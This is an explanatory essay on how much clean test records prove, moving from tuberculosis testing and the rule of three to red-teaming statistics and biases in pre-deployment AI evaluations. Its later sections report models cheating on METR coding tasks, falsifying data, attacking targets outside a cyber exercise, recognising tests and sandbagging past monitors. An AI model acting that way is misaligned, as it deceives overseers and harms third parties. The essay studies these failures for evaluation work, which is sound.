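
### How doctors use the same limits

Doctors face this problem when they can treat a patient immediately, send them home or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the two limits for medicine, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*.

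Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, give the example of patients in Uganda who had HIV and symptoms of tuberculosis, but whose sputum showed no tuberculosis bacteria under a microscope. Xpert, a genetic test, detects 61% of tuberculosis cases in such patients and is negative for 99% of those without the disease. Decroo and colleagues assume treatment is worthwhile if the probability of tuberculosis is at least 12%, a figure from Rwanda.

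About 17% of these patients had tuberculosis. A negative Xpert result would reduce that probability to about 7%, so the doctor should withhold treatment. But if a patient's other symptoms put the probability at 30%, a negative result would reduce it only to about 14%, and the doctor should treat anyway. Decroo and colleagues, using a rounded scale, found that the doctor should treat despite a negative result when the initial probability is above 28%. The exact calculation gives 26%. In the study they discuss, 22 of the 90 patients who started treatment had a negative Xpert result and 50 had no Xpert result. Treating those 72 could have been reasonable if the doctors already had strong grounds for suspecting the disease.

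The useful range also moves when a mistake does more harm. De Rooij and colleagues report how doctors responded to hypothetical cases of hospital patients with HIV. For stable patients, the doctors' choices implied that Xpert was useful between probabilities of 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, who might die without treatment, the range was 0.08% to 23%.

People may disagree about whether a test is useful because they weigh the two mistakes differently. Calculations based on deaths and illness usually favour treating tuberculosis once its probability reaches 2% to 3%, whereas most doctors say they would wait for 20% to 50%. Missing a case is roughly 30 to 50 times as bad as treating a healthy patient under the first range, but only one to four times as bad under the second. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail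 to prevent.

### What zero failures can establish

Some systems do serious harm only once in thousands of uses. An authority might test such a system many times and approve it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an unacceptable system fails once in 1,000 uses on average. It will pass 100 independent trials without a failure about 90% of the time. Even if acceptable systems never fail, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is only about 1.1, so the record hardly changes the odds that the system is acceptable.

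A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent trials in a row. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an authority needs 299 trials without a failure.

Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in a group that size, so they also planned a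 comparison group.

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing, not that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable. Suppose that half of all systems fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. After 299 clean trials, the odds that a system is acceptable are about 20 to 1. Those odds justify a licence if L is 10, but not if L is 100.

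The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. A drug tested on 300 people gets an upper limit of 1% for every side effect that nobody had, even those it never causes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate after 300 trials without a failure would be 0.33%, so an authority that used 1% would overstate the expected harm threefold. Another common "neutral" starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. The authority should therefore state its starting assumption.

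Researchers can also mistake a lack of data for a change in behaviour. In the first analysis for *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models respond when their tools fail, none of the 90 groups of trials at the three rarest failure rates contained a real tool failure, because the groups were too small for failures to be likely. A graph of the combined results could have suggested that the models stopped responding to failures at those rates, when there were none to respond to.

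### How many clean trials would justify a licence?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and the main calculations are easy to check.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is acceptable, within a fixed testing budget. Evidence that the model is acceptable and evidence that it is unacceptable have separate ceilings, and the first matters more for a licence. With a fixed set of test prompts, the strongest evidence that a model is acceptable is a run with no harmful output.

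To calculate how strong that evidence is, Kaur compares an unacceptable model with harm rate p to an acceptable one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is:

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n$$

Kaur writes this ratio the other way up, so smaller values are stronger evidence for release. A clean record is strong enough when the inverted ratio is no more than

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\times\text{prior odds}},$$

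where the prior odds are the odds before testing that the model is unacceptable, π/(1 − π). This is the same approval rule as before, turned upside down. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01, so a clean record must be at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model. The number of trials is then approximately 2 ln(1/τ)/p:

| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Kaur's requirement at L = 100 and even odds | Requirement if acceptable models never fail |
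|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

Kaur's figures are arithmetically correct. The last column uses the same formula but assumes that acceptable models never do the harm, which roughly halves the requirement.

The number of trials required rises much faster with the rarity of the harm than with the cost ratio, L. Increasing L from 100 to 1,000 raises the first requirement from 915 to 1,372, while making the harm ten times rarer raises it to 9,204. A more severe harm can raise the number of trials in both ways, because it increases L and lowers the harm rate at which a model becomes unacceptable.

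If acceptable models do harm at half the unacceptable rate, a licensing rule based on these figures would reject nearly all of them. A clean record over 915 trials would be strong evidence that a model is acceptable, but only about 1% of acceptable models would have one. A better rule would allow some failures and use more trials. With 3,000 trials and up to 15 harmful outputs allowed, every passing result would still have a likelihood ratio of at least 100, and about 57% of acceptable models would pass. Kaur's requirements are more practical if acceptable models almost never do the harm, but in that case the smaller figures in the last column apply.

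Kaur also calculates what an authority could learn from at most 100,000 independent trials. If the unacceptable harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a record with no harmful results cannot double the odds that a model is acceptable. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare, and the limit of 100,000 is also an assumption. A million automated trials at one cent each would cost only $10,000, though finding a million meaningfully different prompts may be harder. The limit is more realistic when each trial requires an expert or takes a model many hours.

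### What Kaur's audit of eight test suites found

Kaur compared eight existing test suites with these requirements, using each suite's prompt count and assumed harm rates, without running the suites on any model. For example, AdvBench has 520 prompts. If an unacceptable model does harm once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in 200, a clean AdvBench run multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by about 14. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it multiplies them by only 1.3, and the unacceptable model has a 59% chance of a clean run. Seven of the eight suites had at least the 299 prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none had the 2,995 needed at 1 in 1,000.

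Comparing two models is harder. Kaur calculated how often each suite would detect the difference between a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 and one with half that rate. The figures ranged from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. To detect the difference 80% of the time, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit covers tests with different purposes. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A run with no failures on either would be little evidence of how often a model helps with dangerous requests, however many questions the test had. Kaur acknowledges these differences and says the audit doesn't rank the suites by quality.

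Kaur also says that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure, and gives the example of AdvBench at a harm rate of 1 in 100. This is correct but easy to misinterpret, because both results in that example are evidence that the model is acceptable. Over 520 prompts, an unacceptable model would produce about 5.2 harmful outputs on average and an acceptable one about 2.6, so a single harmful output favors the acceptable model with a likelihood ratio of about 7. Zero harmful outputs is even stronger evidence. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful output is evidence that the model is unacceptable, and is stronger evidence than a clean record.

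### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

A skilled team can learn more from one red-teaming campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign produces harmful output from 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to get harmful output, the likelihood ratio in favor of the model being acceptable is 0.9/0.1 = 9, the same as for a pass on the 90% test. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, reaching that ratio with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean trials.

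The strength of the evidence from a failed attack also depends on how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur compares the first campaign with another that also succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models, but against 85% of acceptable ones. If the second campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. Five independent failures of that campaign multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by 7.6, which is less than a single failure of the first campaign does. If an attack works equally well on both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur's rates are illustrative, not measured.

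To measure the success rate against unacceptable models, testers need a model they already know can do the harm. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but rarely report how often their attacks work on them. The rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because testers must be confident that the models are acceptable. The measured errors of real evaluations therefore matter as much as the number of prompts.

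Testers also need to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one after reading the last answer, has run one campaign rather than 100 independent trials. With L at 100 and even odds, three failed campaigns like the first would be enough, because 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. This holds only if the campaigns fail independently. If the teams running them all lack the same technique, the second and third failures add little evidence.

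### When the trials are not independent

Fixed prompts can have the same problem. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 AdvBench prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

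Correlation between successive results can have an even larger effect. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make another more likely. Suppose software fails in 1% of trials. If the failures are independent, it has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If half of its failures are followed immediately by another, the chance is 22%, and if 90% are, it is 73%. In the extreme case, where the first result determines all the others, 299 trials without a failure provide no more evidence than one.

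More testing may not remove this doubt. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's safety software has no faults, and wants to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 10% chance that the test results are positively correlated. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, clean tests cannot raise the assessor's confidence above 87.5%, which is odds of 7 to 1, so if L were 100, no number of clean tests would justify a licence.

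If the software almost certainly has some faults, clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. Software that fails independently once in 100,000 uses has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a million tests without failing. After a million clean results, it may be more likely that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. In Salako and Zhao's example of self-driving cars, a few failures can make it possible to gain more confidence from further testing. A failure followed by a success at least shows that the results don't all repeat the first. These calculations are deliberately pessimistic, and an assessor with good evidence that the tests are independent need not accept them.

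Even independent trials may test the wrong kind of request. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts were much more similar to one another than to the real requests. A clean record on one kind of request cannot be used to limit estimates of harm from another unless there is reason to expect similar behaviour. The real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the test prompts represent deliberate attacks.

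Other methods might make Kaur's limits less restrictive. Testers could count warning signs that occur more often than the harm itself, if they knew how the two were related. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk over many more queries. These probabilities provide more information per query than yes-or-no results. But the prediction depends on the test queries resembling later ones and on the pattern continuing beyond the tested range. Kaur says that a search method would also change the limits if the effort it required grew more slowly than 1/p as harms became rarer.

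### When an adversary can wait for the licence

A system may also behave differently after it receives its licence. The single-author preprint *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, October 2026) considers an adversary who can interfere with an AI system but does nothing until the authority approves the system. Until then, the authority cannot distinguish it from a system that nobody has attacked. The paper compares this with cars that met emissions limits only during official tests.

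Singh proves that no test before approval can rule out substantial later harm if an adversary knows when the authority has approved the system and can still interfere afterwards, and if nobody monitors the system or can withdraw the approval. The expected extra harm then grows in proportion to how long people use the system. A stricter test reduces this harm only if it approves fewer systems, including those that nobody has attacked.

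Monitoring can limit the extra harm if an alarm permanently ends the approval. In Singh's simulated tasks, it reduced the number of violations, partly because it stopped the systems before they could do more tasks. It cannot undo harm that happens before the alarm, so it is less useful when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### What to do when a test cannot decide

An authority with an inconclusive test can refuse by default, approve by default or look for a different kind of evidence. The better default depends on the base rate, π, and on how many times worse a false approval is than a false refusal, L. Without useful test results, approving everyone does less expected harm than refusing everyone if π is below 1/(1 + L), which is just under 1% when L = 100. At that value of L and a base rate of 20%, approving 1,000 applicants would do as much expected harm as 20,000 false refusals,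 while refusing them all would cause 800 false refusals. At a base rate of 0.05%, approving them all would do as much expected harm as 50 false refusals, while refusing them all would cause about 1,000.

A test that cannot change the decision may still be worth running if it informs another one. Decroo and colleagues note that Xpert also detects resistance to an important tuberculosis drug, so a doctor who has already decided to treat may still need the result. Similarly, an authority might use an inconclusive test to decide what conditions to attach to a licence.

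The authority can also combine a weak test with other evidence. At L = 1,000 and a base rate of 10%, the 90% test cannot justify a licence alone, because a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the authority needs 111. But after a pass, independent evidence with a ratio of about 12 would be enough. For AI models, Kaur suggests studying a model's internal workings, testing how much it helps people do something dangerous, or asking experts for structured judgements. Kaur has not worked out how strong such evidence could be or how to combine it, so an authority would have to justify its own estimate. The authority could instead issue a limited licence first, if it could observe the system and stop it before serious harm.

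## How inaccurate are pre-deployment evaluations of AI models?

Pre-deployment evaluations of AI models range from close to accurate to wrong by a factor of twenty or more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave with the rates after release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The largest errors described below came mainly from how testers set up or scored the test, so adding more tasks of the same kind would not have removed them.

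### Random error and bias

Random error is the part of a test's error that would change if testers ran the model again or drew new tasks of the same kind. Systematic error, or bias, is the part that would stay the same.

A time-horizon measurement shows how large random error can be. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives a model coding tasks and estimates its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Each end of the range differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2. If all of that uncertainty came from having too few tasks, using four times as many would narrow the range to about 110 to 240 minutes. The authority could allow for the remaining noise with the threshold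 formula given earlier.

The right remedy for bias depends on its source. The table assumes that the test measures a dangerous ability or a harmful behaviour, so a model that looks worse than it is may wrongly be refused a licence.

| Source of error | Effect on how dangerous the model looks | Mistake it makes more likely | Do more tasks of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks or few runs | Either way | Either | Yes |
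| Weak elicitation | Too safe | False approval | No |
| Scoring that rejects correct work | Too safe | False approval | No |
| Scoring that accepts incomplete or copied work | Too dangerous | False refusal | No |
| Tasks unlike real use | Either way | Either | No |
| Model behaves better because it recognises a test | Too safe | False approval | No |
| Model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real | Too dangerous | False refusal | No |

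### A bias that more testing makes worse

Suppose an authority gives models a set of dangerous tasks and scores each model by the share it fails, so a higher score is better. With the best possible elicitation, unacceptable models would fail 40% of the tasks and acceptable ones 60%. The authority sets its pass threshold at 50%. But its testers are poor at elicitation, and every model fails 15 percentage points more of the tasks than it would with the best elicitation. An unacceptable model now fails 55% on average, which is above the pass threshold.

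| Number of tasks | Unacceptable models that get a licence, full elicitation | Unacceptable models that get a licence, weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 69% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 400 | under 0.01% | 98% |

With weak elicitation, extra tasks increase the number of false approvals, because they reduce the noise in the score but not its bias. If the authority knew that the bias was 15 points for every model, it could correct for it by raising the threshold to 65%.

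It is harder to correct a bias that differs from model to model. Suppose the bias averages 15 points but has a standard deviation, b, of 10 points. If s is the noise from a single task and n is the number of tasks, the total noise in a score is given by:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{s^2}{n}+b^2$$

Here s is roughly 50 points, because a model either passes a task or fails it. With 400 tasks, the first term is about 6 and the second is 100. The noise is therefore about 10 points and the separation is 1.9, and even unlimited tasks would not raise the separation above 2. An authority that considered only the number of tasks would put the noise at 2.5 points and the separation at 8.

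Ignoring the variation in bias also puts the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal (L = 100) and 10% of models are unacceptable. The formula then puts the threshold less than one point above the midpoint between the two averages. The authority licenses 15% of unacceptable models, and the total harm per 1,000 applicants equals about 1,650 false refusals, compared with 900 if it refused everyone. With the correct noise, the threshold is 13 points above the midpoint and the harm falls to about 680, although the authority refuses 61% of acceptable models.

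### Weak elicitation

Published research on AI models often uses weak elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They scored the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In the median paper, the model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

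That figure depends partly on guesses, because most papers do not state when their tests took place. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers also often omit test settings, and only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

These papers are mostly about fields such as medicine, law and education, and they don't measure how well developers test a model before release. A developer at least tests the right model, but it still has to choose the reasoning effort, tools, prompts and number of attempts, and small losses from these choices can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine such choices kept 95% of a model's ability, only 63% would remain, and at 90% each, only 39%. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which they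 call a simplification because a good choice in one place can make up for a poor one elsewhere.

In earlier work by METR on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, changes in elicitation made a much larger difference than changes of model version. An authority that compares a well-elicited old model with a hastily tested new one could therefore conclude that the new model is less capable when it is actually more capable.

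### When scoring decides the result

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a scoring rule can matter. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The model often cheated, which in METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

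| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Changing the rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. The interval in the top row spans a factor of only 8, because it accounts for random error but assumes the usual rule is right. If an authority refused to license any model with an estimated horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the usual rule and fail under the other two.

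Repeating the same tasks would not settle how to score runs in which a model cheats. Testers do not learn from such a run whether the model could have done the task properly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's coding ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Cheating that nobody notices counts as a success whichever rule testers use.

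METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR may well be right, but a licensing authority that reasoned the same way would be relying partly on the applicant's own figures.

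### Tests that mark correct work as wrong

A test can also contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models make changes to real software projects and the results are checked automatically. A first filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Software engineers, five to each task, also reviewed the flagged tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The audit could have missed broken tasks that the filter didn't flag.

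*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes *SWE-Bench Pro*. Its audit covered the whole set and put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

The faults lower some scores and raise others. Some automated checks require details missing from the instructions, such as a particular name for a piece of code, so they reject work that follows the instructions. Others are too weak and accept incomplete work. The engineers named weak checks as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

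Models' scores on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score only about 70%, so some passes must have come from broken tasks. Weak checks explain some of these passes, but by the engineers' figures, sound and weakly checked tasks together make up only about 75% of the test. The model that scored 80.3% apparently also passed tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, amounting to at least another 5% of the test. It may have guessed what the checks required or seen the answers.

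There is evidence that some models had access to answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI had already stopped recommending the test's predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

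A scorer that rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. Suppose it accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that solves 20% of the tasks will score 24%, and one that solves 80% will score 66%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42. If an authority checked this scorer only on weak models, it would find the scores slightly too high. It might then lower every score, which would make a strong and possibly dangerous model look even safer.

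SWE-Bench Pro measures ordinary programming, but OpenAI says such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. Simple mistakes can also affect evaluation results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on health questions on 22 September because the earlier evaluation had been misconfigured.

### A change of wording

Even a well-scored test may put a model in a situation that differs from real use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. The institute counted how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise.

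When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Random error cannot explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the higher rate is about 9% to 15%. Which rate better predicts real use depends on how carefully real users write their instructions. An authority that wanted a single number would need to know that, and could not learn it from more runs of either version.

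### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues took records of GPT-5.2's work and asked separate copies of the same model whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. They mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

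A model that can recognise a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of runs in one group of tests for deception and other misbehaviour, in 26.8% of runs in another, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation more often than GPT-5.5's. According to the system card, the rates at a very high reasoning effort were 41.1% of samples for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate at the maximum effort was 50.6%. Forkast reports that in an earlier round Apollo found a rate of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures for GPT-5.5 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the version and the tests, so comparing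 rates from different reports is risky. Apollo also warned that a lower rate could mean either that a model is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is harder to see.

This awareness can make a large sample much less useful. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Considering only random error, the true rate is probably between 0.10% and 0.27%. But suppose Astra never falsified data when it recognised the test. If it recognised the test in half of the runs, its rate in the other half would be 0.34%. If it recognised the test in 99% of the runs, mostly without writing this down, all 17 cases would have come from the remaining 100 runs, a rate of 17%. These shares are invented, but Apollo itself concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the awareness it saw and the three days it had for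 testing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be fake, the 12% rate would overstate the risk in real use. The institute has not yet established whether it did. An authority could not safely assume so, because models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

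### Strategic underperformance

Strategic underperformance means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In a test of dangerous abilities, it makes a model look less capable than it is, as weak elicitation does, but the bias could be largest in the most capable models. A more dangerous model could then get a safer-looking score than a less dangerous one. Raising the pass threshold offers little protection if a model can control how capable it appears.

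OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this from its written reasoning. The finding does not show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but it does mean that an authority cannot treat a lack of suspicious reasoning as proof that a low score is genuine.

Results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats.

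Thezvi favours the explanation that the model sensed it was being evaluated and did less well as a result. That is possible, but the tests may have measured different skills, or some testers may have been better at eliciting the model's capabilities. Whatever the cause, the disagreement is a good reason to assume a larger error than any one tester's confidence interval suggests.

### Checking forecasts after release

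The most direct way to measure an evaluation's error is to compare its forecast with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts how many replies contain each of 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model.

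For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble, cover only some of these misbehaviours. For those, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which is little better than chance.

Forecasting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than the older tests on 6 of the 9 types that both covered, but overall it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 types, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But an authority does not know before release which rates will change.

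The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. An authority with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have wrongly approved the model. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap, because at the real rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would almost never contain as few as two cases.

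To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations, so any large difference from its real rate had to come from the simulation. This simulation bias caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The team has since changed the software they suspected. An authority could check any test the same way, by running it on a released model whose real rate is known and adjusting later results for the difference. This would work only if the bias were similar for the next model.

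The agreement between forecasts and real rates may also overstate the method's accuracy. The same grader produced both, so any misbehaviour it tends to overlook would be missing from both. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included an improvement made after the model's release. The data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and probably would not include harms that occur once in millions of conversations.

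OpenAI later used deployment simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, random error alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels any bias that affects both equally, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in only 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was still about 57%. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it recognised the simulation, though awareness it did not write down could still have affected the result.

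An outside authority might not have access to a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance. An authority that relied on public data would still need to allow for more error than the developer does.

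## What if the authority does not know the base rate?

An authority that does not know the base rate can try to estimate it or use a rule that sets the pass threshold without it. Estimating it is difficult because the authority usually sees how licensed applicants turn out, but never how refused applicants would have turned out. Rules that do not use the base rate rely on some other assumption instead, and they give widely different thresholds.

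### Learning only from licensed applicants

Suppose that 10% of applicants are unacceptable in the lorry simulator example, where scores are centred on 0 and 2 and a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal (L = 10). The authority does not know this base rate but happens to use the best threshold, 1.05. It licenses about 760 of every 1,000 applicants, and after some years it finds that 1.9% of the drivers it licensed were unacceptable. If it mistook that figure for the base rate, the formula for a known base rate would give a threshold of about 0.18. The authority would then license 43% of unacceptable applicants instead of 15%, and the total harm per 1,000 applicants would rise from the equivalent of about 300 false refusals to about 460.

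The authority can do better if it knows the test's error rates. At a threshold of 1.05, 82.8% of acceptable drivers and 14.6% of unacceptable ones pass. The overall pass rate lies between these figures, and its position gives the mix of applicants:

$$\pi=\frac{\text{pass rate of acceptable drivers}-\text{overall pass rate}}{\text{pass rate of acceptable drivers}-\text{pass rate of unacceptable drivers}}=\frac{82.8-76.0}{82.8-14.6}\approx 10\%$$

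This method doesn't require following up any drivers, but small mistakes about the error rates can change the estimate a lot. The authority would estimate a base rate of 6% if it believed that 80% of acceptable drivers pass, but 14% if it believed that 86% do. To measure the error rates, it needs a group of drivers whose true ability it already knows.

Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, points out that the authority cannot observe the proposals that its test deters. A base rate estimated under a strict test may therefore be too low for a looser one.

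### When a looser threshold pays for itself

If the authority can learn an applicant's quality only by licensing them, then licensing a doubtful applicant provides information, a benefit that the earlier formulas leave out. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* (Sherratt and O'Neill, 2023) adds this benefit to signal detection theory. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, because a gambler can find out how well a machine pays only by playing it. In the paper's model, a decision-maker sees a cue, such as a score, and accepts or rejects each case. The decision-maker receives a gain or a loss, and learns which kind of case it was, only after accepting it.

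A decision-maker who always does what looks best on current evidence may reject a whole class of cases after a few bad early results and never find out that most of them were good. Other strategies keep exploring. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one estimate at random from those that are still plausible and acts as if it were true, so it sometimes accepts doubtful cases while evidence is limited, and does so less often as evidence builds up.

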